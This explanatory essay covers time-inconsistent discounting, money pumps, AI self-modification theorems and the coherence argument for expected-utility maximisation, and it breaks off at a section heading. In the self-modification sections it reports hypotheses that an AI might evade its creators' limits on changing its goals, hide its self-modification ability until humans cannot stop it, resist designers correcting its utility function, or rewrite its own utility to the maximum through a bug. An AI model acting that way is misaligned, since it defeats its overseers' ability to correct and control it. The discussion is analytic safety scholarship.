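# Time inconsistency, coherence and self-modification in arguments about advanced AI

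## What makes an agent time-inconsistent, and what does it cost?

An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes plans that it later wants to abandon even though it has learned nothing new. For example, someone might decide every evening to start saving tomorrow, then put it off again every morning. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s, and it has figured in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2007. Several writers on AI risk argue that capable agents would avoid or repair such inconsistencies, because others could exploit them, and would end up acting as maximisers of expected utility. The strength of that argument depends partly on how an inconsistency arises and how much an agent loses by it.

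### Utility, expected utility and discounting

A utility function gives each outcome a numerical score that represents how much an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of outcomes scored 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes that gamble over a certain outcome scored 4.

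*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes discounted utility theory as an extension of expected utility theory to preferences about when outcomes occur. The theory goes back to Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson in the early twentieth century. It adds a discount function, which sets how much weight an agent gives a reward according to when it arrives. The agent multiplies each reward by its weight, adds up the results and picks the plan with the highest total.

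Under exponential (or geometric) discounting, a reward's weight shrinks by the same proportion for every extra period of delay. A reward t periods away has weight δ^t, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 is worth 90 one period ahead and 81 two periods ahead. This is the usual choice in economics and computer science, partly because it keeps the total finite for an agent that may live forever and fits a fixed interest rate or a constant risk of dying. But *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) reminds theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Samuelson picked it for convenience and stressed that it was arbitrary. Most other discount functions behave quite differently. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, as 1/(1+t) does.

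### A preference reversal, and how to exploit it

Miller and Yampolskiy give an example with exactly that function, counting t in days. On Tuesday an agent will choose between 16 on the spot and 30 on Wednesday. What it thinks of the two depends on the day:

| Day of judgement | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

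On Monday the agent wants to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. The only change is that both dates are a day closer, and a switch caused by that alone is a preference reversal. An exponential discounter cannot switch like this. It compares 16δ with 30δ² on Monday and 16 with 30δ on Tuesday. The Monday values are the Tuesday values multiplied by δ, so their order is the same on both days.

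A trader can profit from the reversal. Suppose the agent is due to receive 16 on Tuesday, and the trader holds a claim to 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the trader offers to exchange the two for a fee of 1. The agent accepts, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 8. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.50, and the agent accepts, since 16 − 0.50 = 15.50 is more than 15. The agent ends with its original 16 minus 1.50 in fees, or 14.50, and the trader has the claim to 30 again, plus 1.50.

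This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The trader could charge fees of up to just under 2 on Monday and just under 1 on Tuesday. Once the agent has received its 16, it has nothing left to swap, so the trader needs another pair of dated rewards to run the pump again.

It also works only on a naive agent, one that does not foresee its own preference reversals. A sophisticated agent foresees them and plans around them. When offered Monday's exchange, it works out that it would pay to reverse the exchange on Tuesday. Accepting therefore means paying 1 on Monday and getting 15.50 on Tuesday, which is worth 7.75 − 1 = 6.75 on Monday. Keeping the 16 is worth 8, so the agent refuses. But on Monday it would pay up to 2 for a binding arrangement that delivers the 30 on Wednesday whatever it wants on Tuesday, because the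 30 is then worth 10 to it and the 16 only 8.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) opened the subject and described two ways to cope with time inconsistency. You can bind your future self, or choose the best plan among those you will actually carry out. Strotz did the first by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, which lost him some interest. He thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and because they will give something up to keep their options open.

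The agent in the example can maximise expected utility at every moment and still be time-inconsistent. On both Monday and Tuesday, it ranks its options by the same discount function and prefers the one with the highest total. If the rewards were uncertain, it could weight them by their probabilities without error. Miller and Yampolskiy note that economists call an agent rational if it can compare any two options, its preferences are not circular, and it acts on them. This definition doesn't require Monday's ranking to agree with Tuesday's. Strotz likewise found "nothing patently irrational" in a conflict between a person's present and later preferences, so long as the person takes the prospect of it into account.

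The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2020 that predictable changes of mind are a strong sign of irrationality. He added that discounting the future merely because it is the future is also irrational, even when done with perfect consistency.

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

The agent in the example reverses its preference because the relative weight it gives the two days changes. On Monday, it weights Tuesday 1.5 times as much as Wednesday (1/2 against 1/3). On Tuesday, it weights Tuesday twice as much (1 against 1/2). So it switches from the later reward to the earlier one whenever the later reward is between 1.5 and 2 times as large, and 30 is 1.875 times 16.

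Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved a general theorem along these lines. They allow the agent a fresh list of weights at every age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives, at time k, to a reward arriving at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when each later list is a rescaling of the original one, that is, when for every k there is a number α_k such that

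d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. The other half uses an environment with a single choice, between one reward at an earlier date and another at a later date. If the ratio between the two dates' weights has changed since the start, the agent will change its mind about some pair of rewards, one whose ratio falls between the old value and the new. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between the weights of any two dates fixed, which means rescaling the whole list.

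Strotz showed in 1955 that an agent whose weights depend only on delay is time-consistent only if it discounts exponentially. Suppose a reward n days away always has the weight w(n). If Monday is day 0, the agent gives day n the weight w(n) on Monday and w(n−1) on Tuesday, when that day is one day nearer. Consistency requires a single number α such that w(n−1) = α · w(n) for every n. Writing γ for 1/α gives w(1) = γ · w(0), then w(2) = γ² · w(0), and in general w(n) = γⁿ · w(0), which is exponential discounting. Strotz, who worked in continuous time, called this the harmony case. In his example, someone who in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the two years still have the same relative importance.

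The result depends on the assumption that weights depend on delay alone, which summaries often omit. Strotz kept it in view, noting that the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26 may count for more or less because that day is so many months off, or because it is one's birthday. A weight based on the birthday does not change as the date approaches. So any set of weights is time-consistent if the agent attaches them to calendar dates and never changes them. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that cares equally about every reward up to a fixed final date and not at all about anything later. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) discusses power discounting, with weights of t^(−β), where t is counted from a fixed starting point. An agent with these weights becomes more far-sighted with age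 but never revises a plan.

Hyperbolic discounting causes no inconsistency if the agent keeps the weights it first gave to each date. If the agent in the example still used Monday's weights on Tuesday, it would still value the options at 8 and 10 and would wait for the 30. Miller and Yampolskiy's proposal for self-repair builds on this. A time-consistent agent therefore has to discount exponentially only if it also applies the same discount function from each new present.

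### From endless delay to negligible loss

In the worst case, a time-inconsistent agent gets no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on towards 1. An agent with a two-step horizon gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to anything after that. At step 1 it decides to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. It repeats this at every step and never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values collecting at steps 1 to 4 at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and about 0.58, so it plans to collect at step 3 and carries out that plan.

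The two-step agent can avoid this outcome if it anticipates what its future selves will do. Lattimore and Hutter treat those selves as players in a game, one for each time step, and look for a policy that no single self would gain by departing from. Under their assumptions, at least one such policy always exists. This example has two, collecting at the first odd-numbered step and collecting at the first even-numbered one. The self at step 1 does better by leaving the collection to the self at step 2. That self takes the 2/3 because, if it waited, the next collection would come at step 4, beyond its horizon. So a sophisticated agent gets 2/3 where a naive one gets zero. However, different policies of this kind can yield different rewards, and there is no settled theory of how the selves would agree on one. Lattimore and Hutter count that as a further reason to give agents time-consistent discounting.

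Most inconsistencies are presumably milder than a two-step horizon. To see how much a mild one can cost, Lattimore and Hutter define the agent's regret as the value of its best initial plan minus the value of what it actually goes on to do, both judged by its initial weights. They prove that

regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t).

Each D is the sum, over all remaining dates, of the absolute differences between the weights at two times, and t is the step by which the original plan has at most ε of value left to deliver. If the weights hardly change from step to step, the regret is small, so rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights do almost no harm. But the terms add up, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret comes close to the bound, so a slight drift sustained over a very long life could still matter.

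How much time inconsistency harms an agent depends on the environment as well as the discount function. Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, which is formally the same defect as the two-step horizon. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games reward putting things off.

Lamont and colleagues looked for time-inconsistent behaviour in a simulation. At each of 200 steps, their agent, which knew its environment completely, could take a reward of 4 or follow a path that paid 1,000 after six steps. Its discount function was 1/(1 + κn) for a delay of n steps, and they tried eleven values of κ between 1.0 and 3.0. The agent acted inconsistently only at κ = 1.8. At every step, it planned to take the 4 now and start on the path immediately afterwards. It never started, and collected 792 in total when 33,000 was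 possible. The particular value of κ deserves little weight, because the procrastination must depend partly on details of the program. Worked by hand, the published formula and rewards make starting at once worth about 100 at that setting and waiting a step worth about 89. It is less surprising that the inconsistency appeared at only one of the eleven settings, because a hyperbolic discounter reverses its preference only when the rewards fall within a certain range.

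### War or bargaining between selves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took a more pessimistic view in the January 2008 essay "Against Discount Rates". Yudkowsky argued that any non-exponential discounting forces an agent into war with its future selves. For example, in 2008 you pay a dollar to make sure that you will get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010. In 2009 you pay another dollar to get B after all.

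Yudkowsky did not consider exponential discounting a remedy, even though an agent can apply it with perfect consistency. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, relayed a one-line summary of his essay, that we should not care less about the future than about the present. A rate of 5 per cent a year, compounded, would justify sparing one person from torture today even if it meant that 168 people were tortured a century later.

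One reader replied that the talk of war was overdone. Time-inconsistent goals are different goals, and two people with different goals do not have to fight. They can bargain, or make commitments that a third party enforces. The self of 2008 can also predict what the self of 2009 will do, so it has no reason to spend the first dollar.

The reply seems right about the two dollars, since the sophisticated agent used the same reasoning to turn down Monday's trade. Commitment can also be cheap. Suppose the agent promises on Monday to pay slightly more than 1 if it takes the 16 on Tuesday, and someone can enforce the promise. Taking the 16 is then worth a little less than 15 on Tuesday, so the agent waits for the 30 and never pays the penalty.

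An agent that avoids the money pump can still lose something. If nobody can enforce the promise, the agent has to settle on Monday for an option worth 8 when one worth 10 was available. If somebody can enforce it, Tuesday's self gets an option it values at 15 instead of one it values at 16. Bargaining determines which self gives way but doesn't remove the conflict between their aims.

### Do inconsistent people earn less?

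Time-inconsistent people did better than consistent people in a Canadian experiment, though one might expect them to end up poorer. In *Inconsistency Pays?*, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) gave 881 people 40 choices between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one, and 32 choices about risk. A typical question offered $65 today or a larger sum in a month, and further questions moved both dates a day, a month or a year into the future. Berg and colleagues classed the 758 people whose answers changed with the move as time-inconsistent, and compared them with the other 123. On paper, the inconsistent subjects' choices were worth $213 more in total on average, in a sample whose highest and lowest totals were $1,159 apart. Controlling for risk-taking, income and success in school barely changed the difference.

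Patience explains much of this, because most of the consistent subjects were consistently impatient. Berg and colleagues valued later payments at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, while the questions offered returns of 5 to 200 per cent for waiting, so waiting was never worse and was usually far better. Someone who always waited would have been perfectly consistent and earned the maximum on these questions. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, conclude that the proper comparison is with a "suitably patient" consistent agent. They also ask why critics single out inconsistency when impatience of any kind lowers earnings.

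It also follows from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that these answers, all given in one session, do not show that anyone will abandon a plan. An answer that changes when both dates move shows that a person does not discount by delay at a constant rate. A student who cares about a particular date, because she needs money before term begins, could give "inconsistent" answers and still stick to every decision. The answers also did not look hyperbolic on the whole: 211 people only became more patient as the dates moved further away, 144 only became less patient, and 403 did both.

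Choices about money may also be a poor test of time-inconsistency. *Working over Time* followed subjects over a period and had them divide up real work as well as payments. It found very little time-inconsistency over money and considerably more over effort, where people tended to favour the present. Subjects who favoured the present when dividing up work were also more likely to want a binding commitment, as a sophisticated agent would.

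## Would an agent that can rewrite itself remove its inconsistencies?

A person who foresees her own preference reversals can only plan around them, but a program that can edit its own code could change the preferences that cause them. This is a form of self-modification, which is any change an agent makes to its own program or preferences, or to those of its successors. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that any system able to improve itself would end up rational in the economists' sense. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was developing self-improving programs at the time.

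### Why a self-improving system would look for its own flaws

The argument starts from the resources that inconsistency wastes. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy, and Omohundro calls anything that uses these up without benefit, by the agent's own values, a vulnerability. The simplest kind is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives round the three cities, spending time and fuel, and is no better off when it returns to where it started. Anyone who can charge it for each leg of the trip can keep taking its money, an arrangement known as a money pump.

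Markets and evolution remove some flaws of this kind. Rivals have an incentive to find a trader's irrationalities and take its money, and natural selection works against animals whose competitors can exploit them. But Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk* that both forces act only on flaws that competitors are exploiting now. The earlier talk describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours a day for a month. Evolution had not removed the flaw because the bird's ancestors never encountered such bumpers. A self-improving system would examine its own design for every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has exploited yet, and remove the ones that take few enough resources to fix. By Omohundro's theorem, an agent with no vulnerabilities left must behave as a maximiser of expected utility.

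How far a system would go in removing its inconsistencies depends on what it would have to give up. Slides from Self-Aware Systems (2011) concede that full rationality takes too many resources, so real systems often have to be irrational, though not arbitrarily so. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that breaking a preference cycle can also require an agent to give up something it values. Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, has criticised Omohundro's proof.

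Time inconsistency also fits the theorem less well than circular preferences do. The vulnerabilities that Omohundro listed in 2007 arise in choices whose outcomes are certain, have known odds or have unknown odds. The agent that chooses between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday may have none of them on either day, because its flaw shows only when you compare the two days. The more general point about waste still applies, since the agent can lose 1.50 in fees for nothing.

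### Changing preferences in order to protect them

Omohundro also claimed that agents will protect their utility functions. A robot that cares only about winning at chess would resist a change that made it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes a mistaken change to a system's own goals as a catastrophe from the system's present point of view.

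The AGI-08 talk allows three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function equals zero. If storage is expensive, the agent might delete parts of the function it never expects to use. It might also make itself want to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and show this to a rival as a deterrent. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds cases of systems under pressure. A very poor system might promote a marketer's products for pay, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

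Only a time-consistent agent can preserve its rankings by leaving its discount formula unchanged. If the agent in the example keeps the formula 1/(1+t) and applies it afresh each day, its ranking of the 16 and the 30 will flip on Tuesday. To keep Monday's ranking, it has to change the formula.

Miller and Yampolskiy think that such an agent would keep the ranking. They generalise the case of retaliation, arguing that an agent may gain by changing its utility function if other agents then treat it better, and that the future selves of a time-inconsistent agent are, in a sense, other agents. The agent cannot simply approve of what those selves will want, because it would then already have their preferences and there would be no inconsistency.

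The repair replaces the discount factor 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where t is the delay before a reward and m is the time since the agent made the change. If the agent makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday, so the rewards of 16 and 30 keep their Monday values of 8 and 10, and the agent waits for the 30.

The repair works because t falls by one each day while m rises by one. Their sum is the time from the change to the reward, which stays the same however close the reward comes. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. In their notation k is the present date and t is the date of the reward, so the delay is t − k. If the agent made the change at time 1, the time since then is k − 1, and

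d(k, t) = 1/(1 + (t − k) + (k − 1)) = 1/t = d(1, t).

Every later list of weights equals the original one, so α_k is always 1. Replacing w(t) with w(t+m) repairs any other discount function w in the same way.

The repair settles the conflict between the agent's selves by giving one of them permanent control. If the agent waited until Tuesday to make the change, it would take the 16 and make Tuesday's weights permanent. Monday's self values that outcome at 8 and the alternative at 10, so it has a reason to act first.

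### What the repair does to patience

Miller and Yampolskiy do not discuss how their repair would affect the agent's patience, but the formula implies that the agent would become more patient over time. The weight on tomorrow relative to today is (1+m)/(2+m), where m is the number of days since the change. This is 1/2 on the day of the change, 2/3 a day later, 10/11 after nine days and 100/101 after 99 days. At first, a reward loses half its weight if it is one day away. A year after the change, it has to be 366 days away to lose half.

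The agent hasn't acquired any new concern for the future. On the first day it already gave days 99 and 100 almost equal weight, and the repair makes its self on day 99 act accordingly. (Over an endless life, weights of 1/(1+t) add up to infinity, so an agent with no final day would need a steeper function such as 1/(1+t)². The repair makes that agent more patient too.)

Other kinds of short-sighted agent would fare differently:

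| Discounting by delay in days | Tomorrow's weight relative to today's, at first | The same ratio 99 days after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1+t) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Full weight up to 30 days ahead, none beyond | 1 | No weight on either day |
| 0.5^t | 0.50 | 0.50 (no repair needed) |

Some proposals aim to make an AI safe by having it care only about the near future, so that it has little to gain from long-term schemes. But a hyperbolic discounter that seems impatient on its first day could become a patient planner just by making its preferences consistent. Designers would miss this if they tested it only on choices between today and tomorrow. They would also need to test it on choices between pairs of distant dates, which show how patient it would be after the change.

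An agent with a moving 30-day horizon would replace it with a fixed final date and look less far ahead as that date approached. Until then, it would have a reason to restrain its later selves, who would otherwise start to care about dates that it ignores. After the final date it would care about nothing, so nobody could rely on it to do useful work or follow instructions.

Steep exponential discounting avoids both outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.5 per day, a reward 30 days away has less than a billionth of the weight of one today, and the agent has no inconsistency to repair. An agent that cares only about the present step has no motive to repair itself either, because it doesn't care what its later selves do. But none of these agents has any reason to avoid harm that comes after the dates it cares about.

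### Why an agent might leave itself unrepaired

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not repair its preferences, at least at first. One is that its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, perhaps because they believed the function was already right. Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat such a barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building another agent to do the forbidden computation. His argument depends on the system being able to get past its creators, so the barrier could still hold back a weaker one.

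The agent may also be able to change itself but not want to. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person, but dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. If he could edit his preferences, he could remove the dislike, but he might feel that this changed too much of himself. The more an agent loses through its inconsistency, the stronger its reluctance must be to keep it from changing. By Lattimore and Hutter's bound, an agent that discounts almost exponentially may lose almost nothing, in which case a slight reluctance is enough.

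Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent could also bind its future self by making it less intelligent or less well informed, so that it defers to the earlier plan. They concede that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the future self will face more situations than the plan can cover.

Ordinary credit would be a less drastic method. Miller and Yampolskiy note elsewhere in the paper that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. Suppose the agent in the example can borrow at 1 per cent a day. On Tuesday it can choose the 30 and immediately borrow 29.70 against it, which is more than 16. It therefore chooses the 30 on both days without changing its preferences, though it may still change its mind about when to spend the money.

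The agent might also postpone the repair. It might hide its ability to modify itself until humans could no longer stop it. Or it might be in too much of a hurry to spare even a few nanoseconds from gathering resources, since the expansion of the universe is carrying some of them out of reach. Both reasons are temporary, and the agent also has a reason not to wait, because a later repair would make permanent the preferences of a later self instead of its current ones.

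But a hyperbolic discounter can postpone a repair indefinitely. Suppose making the repair lowers the agent's utility by 6 that day and raises it by 5 on each later day. Waiting until tomorrow reduces the present value of the loss from 6 to 3 and gives up one day's gain, which is worth 2.5 today. The agent therefore prefers to wait, by 0.5, and the next day it faces the same choice. If it doesn't foresee that it will keep postponing, it never repairs itself.

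The remaining obstacle is relativity. The repair requires a count, m, of the time since the change, but clocks run at different rates for observers moving very fast relative to each other, or near a black hole. If an AGI sent a copy of itself to another star, the copy would return with a lower m than the original and might prefer different trade-offs. This seems the weakest of the six reasons, because the agent needs only an agreed clock, and a travelling copy could calculate how much time had passed on a clock at home.

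Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is plausible for agents that discount by delay alone, since only exponential functions are then consistent, and they are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. But weights attached to fixed dates are always consistent, and Miller and Yampolskiy give no reason to expect one kind of agent over the other. The inconsistency could also be too slight to matter. Their other route to inconsistency, in which an AGI takes over inconsistent preferences from human brains, seems more convincing because it doesn't depend on what fraction of discount functions are consistent.

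### What the theorems on self-modification cover

The main formal results concern agents that are time-consistent from the start. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) considered an agent that chooses at every step both an action and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow next, and proved that it always keeps its current policy. A better policy would have to make a better choice at some point, but the current policy by definition always makes the best choice. The agent therefore won't change its utility function or its discounting. However, the proof assumes that the agent discounts exponentially at a constant rate and changes itself only for a strict improvement. It doesn't cover an agent with a moving horizon, which the same paper describes.

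Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates its future. A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by the utility function it will have by then, so its best move is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score. For example, a chess program could use a bug in its interface to set its utility to 1 for ever. An "ignorant" agent predicts the future as if its current policy will stay in force however it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent between harmless and ruinous changes, and may damage itself by accident.

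A realistic agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, it will make only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Their proof does not need Hibbard's assumption about strict improvement. But the agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function.

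This theorem also assumes exponential discounting. An inconsistent agent that evaluates the future in the same way has a reason to change itself. On Monday, a realistic agent with weights of 1/(1+t) prefers the 30 but foresees that it will take the 16 unless it modifies itself, so it does. Self-repair requires this foresight, which an ignorant agent lacks because, much like a naive agent, it expects to carry out Monday's plan in any case.

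Hibbard and Everitt also assume that the agent always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this. Their agent may choose a plan whose discounted value is up to ε below the best available. With a discount factor of γ, a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times its size at step 1. The agent may therefore accept a change to itself that will cost it as much as

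ε/γ^(t−1)

at step t, up to the most that it could still gain. This limit grows exponentially. If ε is a thousandth of the maximum attainable value, the formula allows a total loss by step 67 when γ is 0.9, and by step 11 when γ is 0.5. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent would do so badly.

Tětek and colleagues found that an agent which discounts too steeply, but otherwise optimises perfectly, loses value by the correct standard, but its maximum loss doesn't grow over time or with the ability to modify itself. Steep discounting speeds up the deterioration only in an agent that also makes mistakes in choosing. Any real system will make some, so designers who use steep exponential discounting to prevent long-term schemes would also make the system care less about what it turns into. By the same reasoning, a repaired hyperbolic agent with weights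 of 1/t would tolerate losses of up to ε × t, a limit that grows only in proportion to the time since the repair.

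## Does avoiding exploitation require maximising expected utility?

Writers on AI risk call Omohundro's line of thought, that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility, the coherence argument. It usually runs like this:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, someone could lead it through a series of choices to a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
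3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

The words "as if" mean that an observer could find utilities and probabilities that fit the system's choices. The system itself need not calculate any. Critics have attacked both premises, and some doubt that we would learn much from the conclusion even if it were true.

### What the theorem covers

People who make the argument often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s. It establishes that an agent's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

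- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it would get otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, but not when C is too likely.

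Nothing here concerns trades, losses or exploitation. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) makes this point against a long list of writers on AI risk. The other theorems these writers cite don't establish the link to exploitation either. The nearest is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns strategies that lose something for no gain but assumes completeness and transitivity. Defending the first premise therefore requires showing, for each axiom, that violating it leads to a sure loss.

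Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tries to show that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. Gustafsson requires a money pump to work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance and predicts its own later choices. An agent with circular preferences can be exploited even under these conditions. Suppose you prefer one lump of sugar in your coffee to two, and two to three, because you can't taste a difference of one lump and want less sugar. But you prefer three lumps to one, because you can taste that difference. You have a cup with one lump, and a trader makes up to three offers. First, you can pay a cent to end the dealing and keep your cup. If you refuse, you can swap it for a cup with two lumps, and if you refuse that, for one with three.

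If you reached the last offer, you would take the three lumps. Refusing two lumps therefore means getting three, so you would take the two. Refusing to pay the cent means getting two lumps, and you would rather have one lump and be a cent poorer. So you pay, although you could have kept the cup for free by refusing every offer. Foresight saved the time-inconsistent agent from Monday's bad trade, but it doesn't prevent this loss.

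### Independence and keeping to a plan

The case for independence rests on time consistency. Take an agent with these two preferences, a version of a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais:

- It prefers 1 million for sure to a 10/11 chance of 5 million.
- It prefers a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million.

No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u(1 million) > 10/11 × u(5 million). The second requires 0.10 × u(5 million) > 0.11 × u(1 million). Dividing by 0.11 gives 10/11 × u(5 million) > u(1 million), which contradicts the first requirement.

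Now suppose the agent has an 11 per cent chance of reaching the choice between the sure million and the gamble. Planning to gamble gives it an 11% × 10/11 = 10% chance of winning 5 million, while planning to take the sure million gives it an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. It prefers the first, so it plans to gamble. But if it reaches the choice, it wants to abandon the plan and take the sure million, even though it made the plan for exactly this case.

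Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) turns a case of this kind into a money pump. A switch determines whether the agent gets the million or the gamble if it reaches the choice, and the switch starts at the million. Before the draw, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If it then reaches the choice, it pays another penny to move the switch back. It would have done better in every case by leaving the switch alone. An agent with foresight would not pay the first penny, but it can still lose. If the switch starts at the gamble, the agent knows it will move it later, so it would pay to lock the switch beforehand. It would then be paying for odds it could have had for free.

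The example illustrates a general proof. Suppose an agent looks only at the options still open to it, carries out its plans, and judges a plan only by the overall odds of each outcome. If it prefers A to B, it will choose A whenever it reaches a choice between them. Since it carries out its plans, it must have planned on A, however small its chance of reaching that choice and whatever it would have got otherwise. And since it judges plans by their overall odds, it must prefer that chance of A to the same chance of B, as the independence axiom requires.

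The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina rejected the assumption that a choice should depend only on the options still open. McClennen's "resolute" agent gambles because it planned to, although it would take the million if it faced the same choice without an earlier plan. In one of Machina's examples, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply choose which child gets it. Once her daughter has won the toss, she doesn't toss again, because her son has already had his chance.

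Gustafsson thinks this kind of resolve is a mistake. On his view, an option the agent can no longer have is a sunk cost and should not affect what it does next. The Allais agent would find resolve hard at the time, since it would have to turn down a million that it now prefers, based on odds that no longer apply.

But the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do, and an agent that can modify itself can avoid the difficulty. Before the draw, it wants its later self to gamble, just as the hyperbolic discounter wants its Tuesday self to wait for the 30, so it has the same reason to change how its later self will choose. Miller and Yampolskiy's repair also makes the agent's choices depend on something in its past, the date of the change. The repaired Allais agent would be time-consistent but would still violate independence, so an agent can remove its time inconsistencies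 without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

### Can an agent leave two options unranked?

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if a dollar is added to the egg. If you were indifferent, as you might be between two pots of ten dollars each, adding a dollar to either one would make you prefer it.

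The agent prefers the egg (A) to the same egg and a dollar less (A-), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A-. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up a dollar poorer with the same egg.

The agent may also refuse to trade B for A-, and Thornley proposes a policy that ensures it does. Under this policy, the agent never takes an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Since it gave up A for B, and A- is worse than A, it keeps B. It loses nothing by refusing, because it doesn't prefer A- to B.

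The policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent foresees the offers. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A and never faced the choice.

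Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump doesn't force an agent to lose, and constructs another pump with four offers. The agent again starts with the egg, and receives each later offer only if it has refused the previous one.

| Offer | What the agent gets by accepting | What it may get by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, less $1 | The egg, less $2, or the album |
| 2 | The egg, less $2 | The album |
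| 3 | The album | The egg, or the album less $1 |
| 4 | The album, less $1 | The egg |

The last column is for a cautious agent, which accepts an offer if refusing could leave it with something worse and could not get it anything better. It might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could therefore leave it with the album less a dollar instead of the album, and could not get it anything better, so it would accept the third. It might accept or refuse the second. Refusing the first therefore risks losing two dollars instead of one, so it pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg by refusing all four offers.

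Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An agent that has turned down the album will not take the album less a dollar, and one that has refused to lose one dollar will not agree to lose two. So if it refuses the first offer, it can only end up with the egg or the album, and it has no reason to pay. Gustafsson would object that the agent is again letting past options influence it. But this influence is much easier to accept here than in the Allais case, because the resolute gambler has to override a present preference, whereas this agent uses its past only to settle choices that its preferences leave open.

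If completeness fails, the other axioms also lose support, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for them assume completeness. His argument that circular preferences are irrational comes earlier and does not depend on that assumption.

### Would it pay to fill the gaps?

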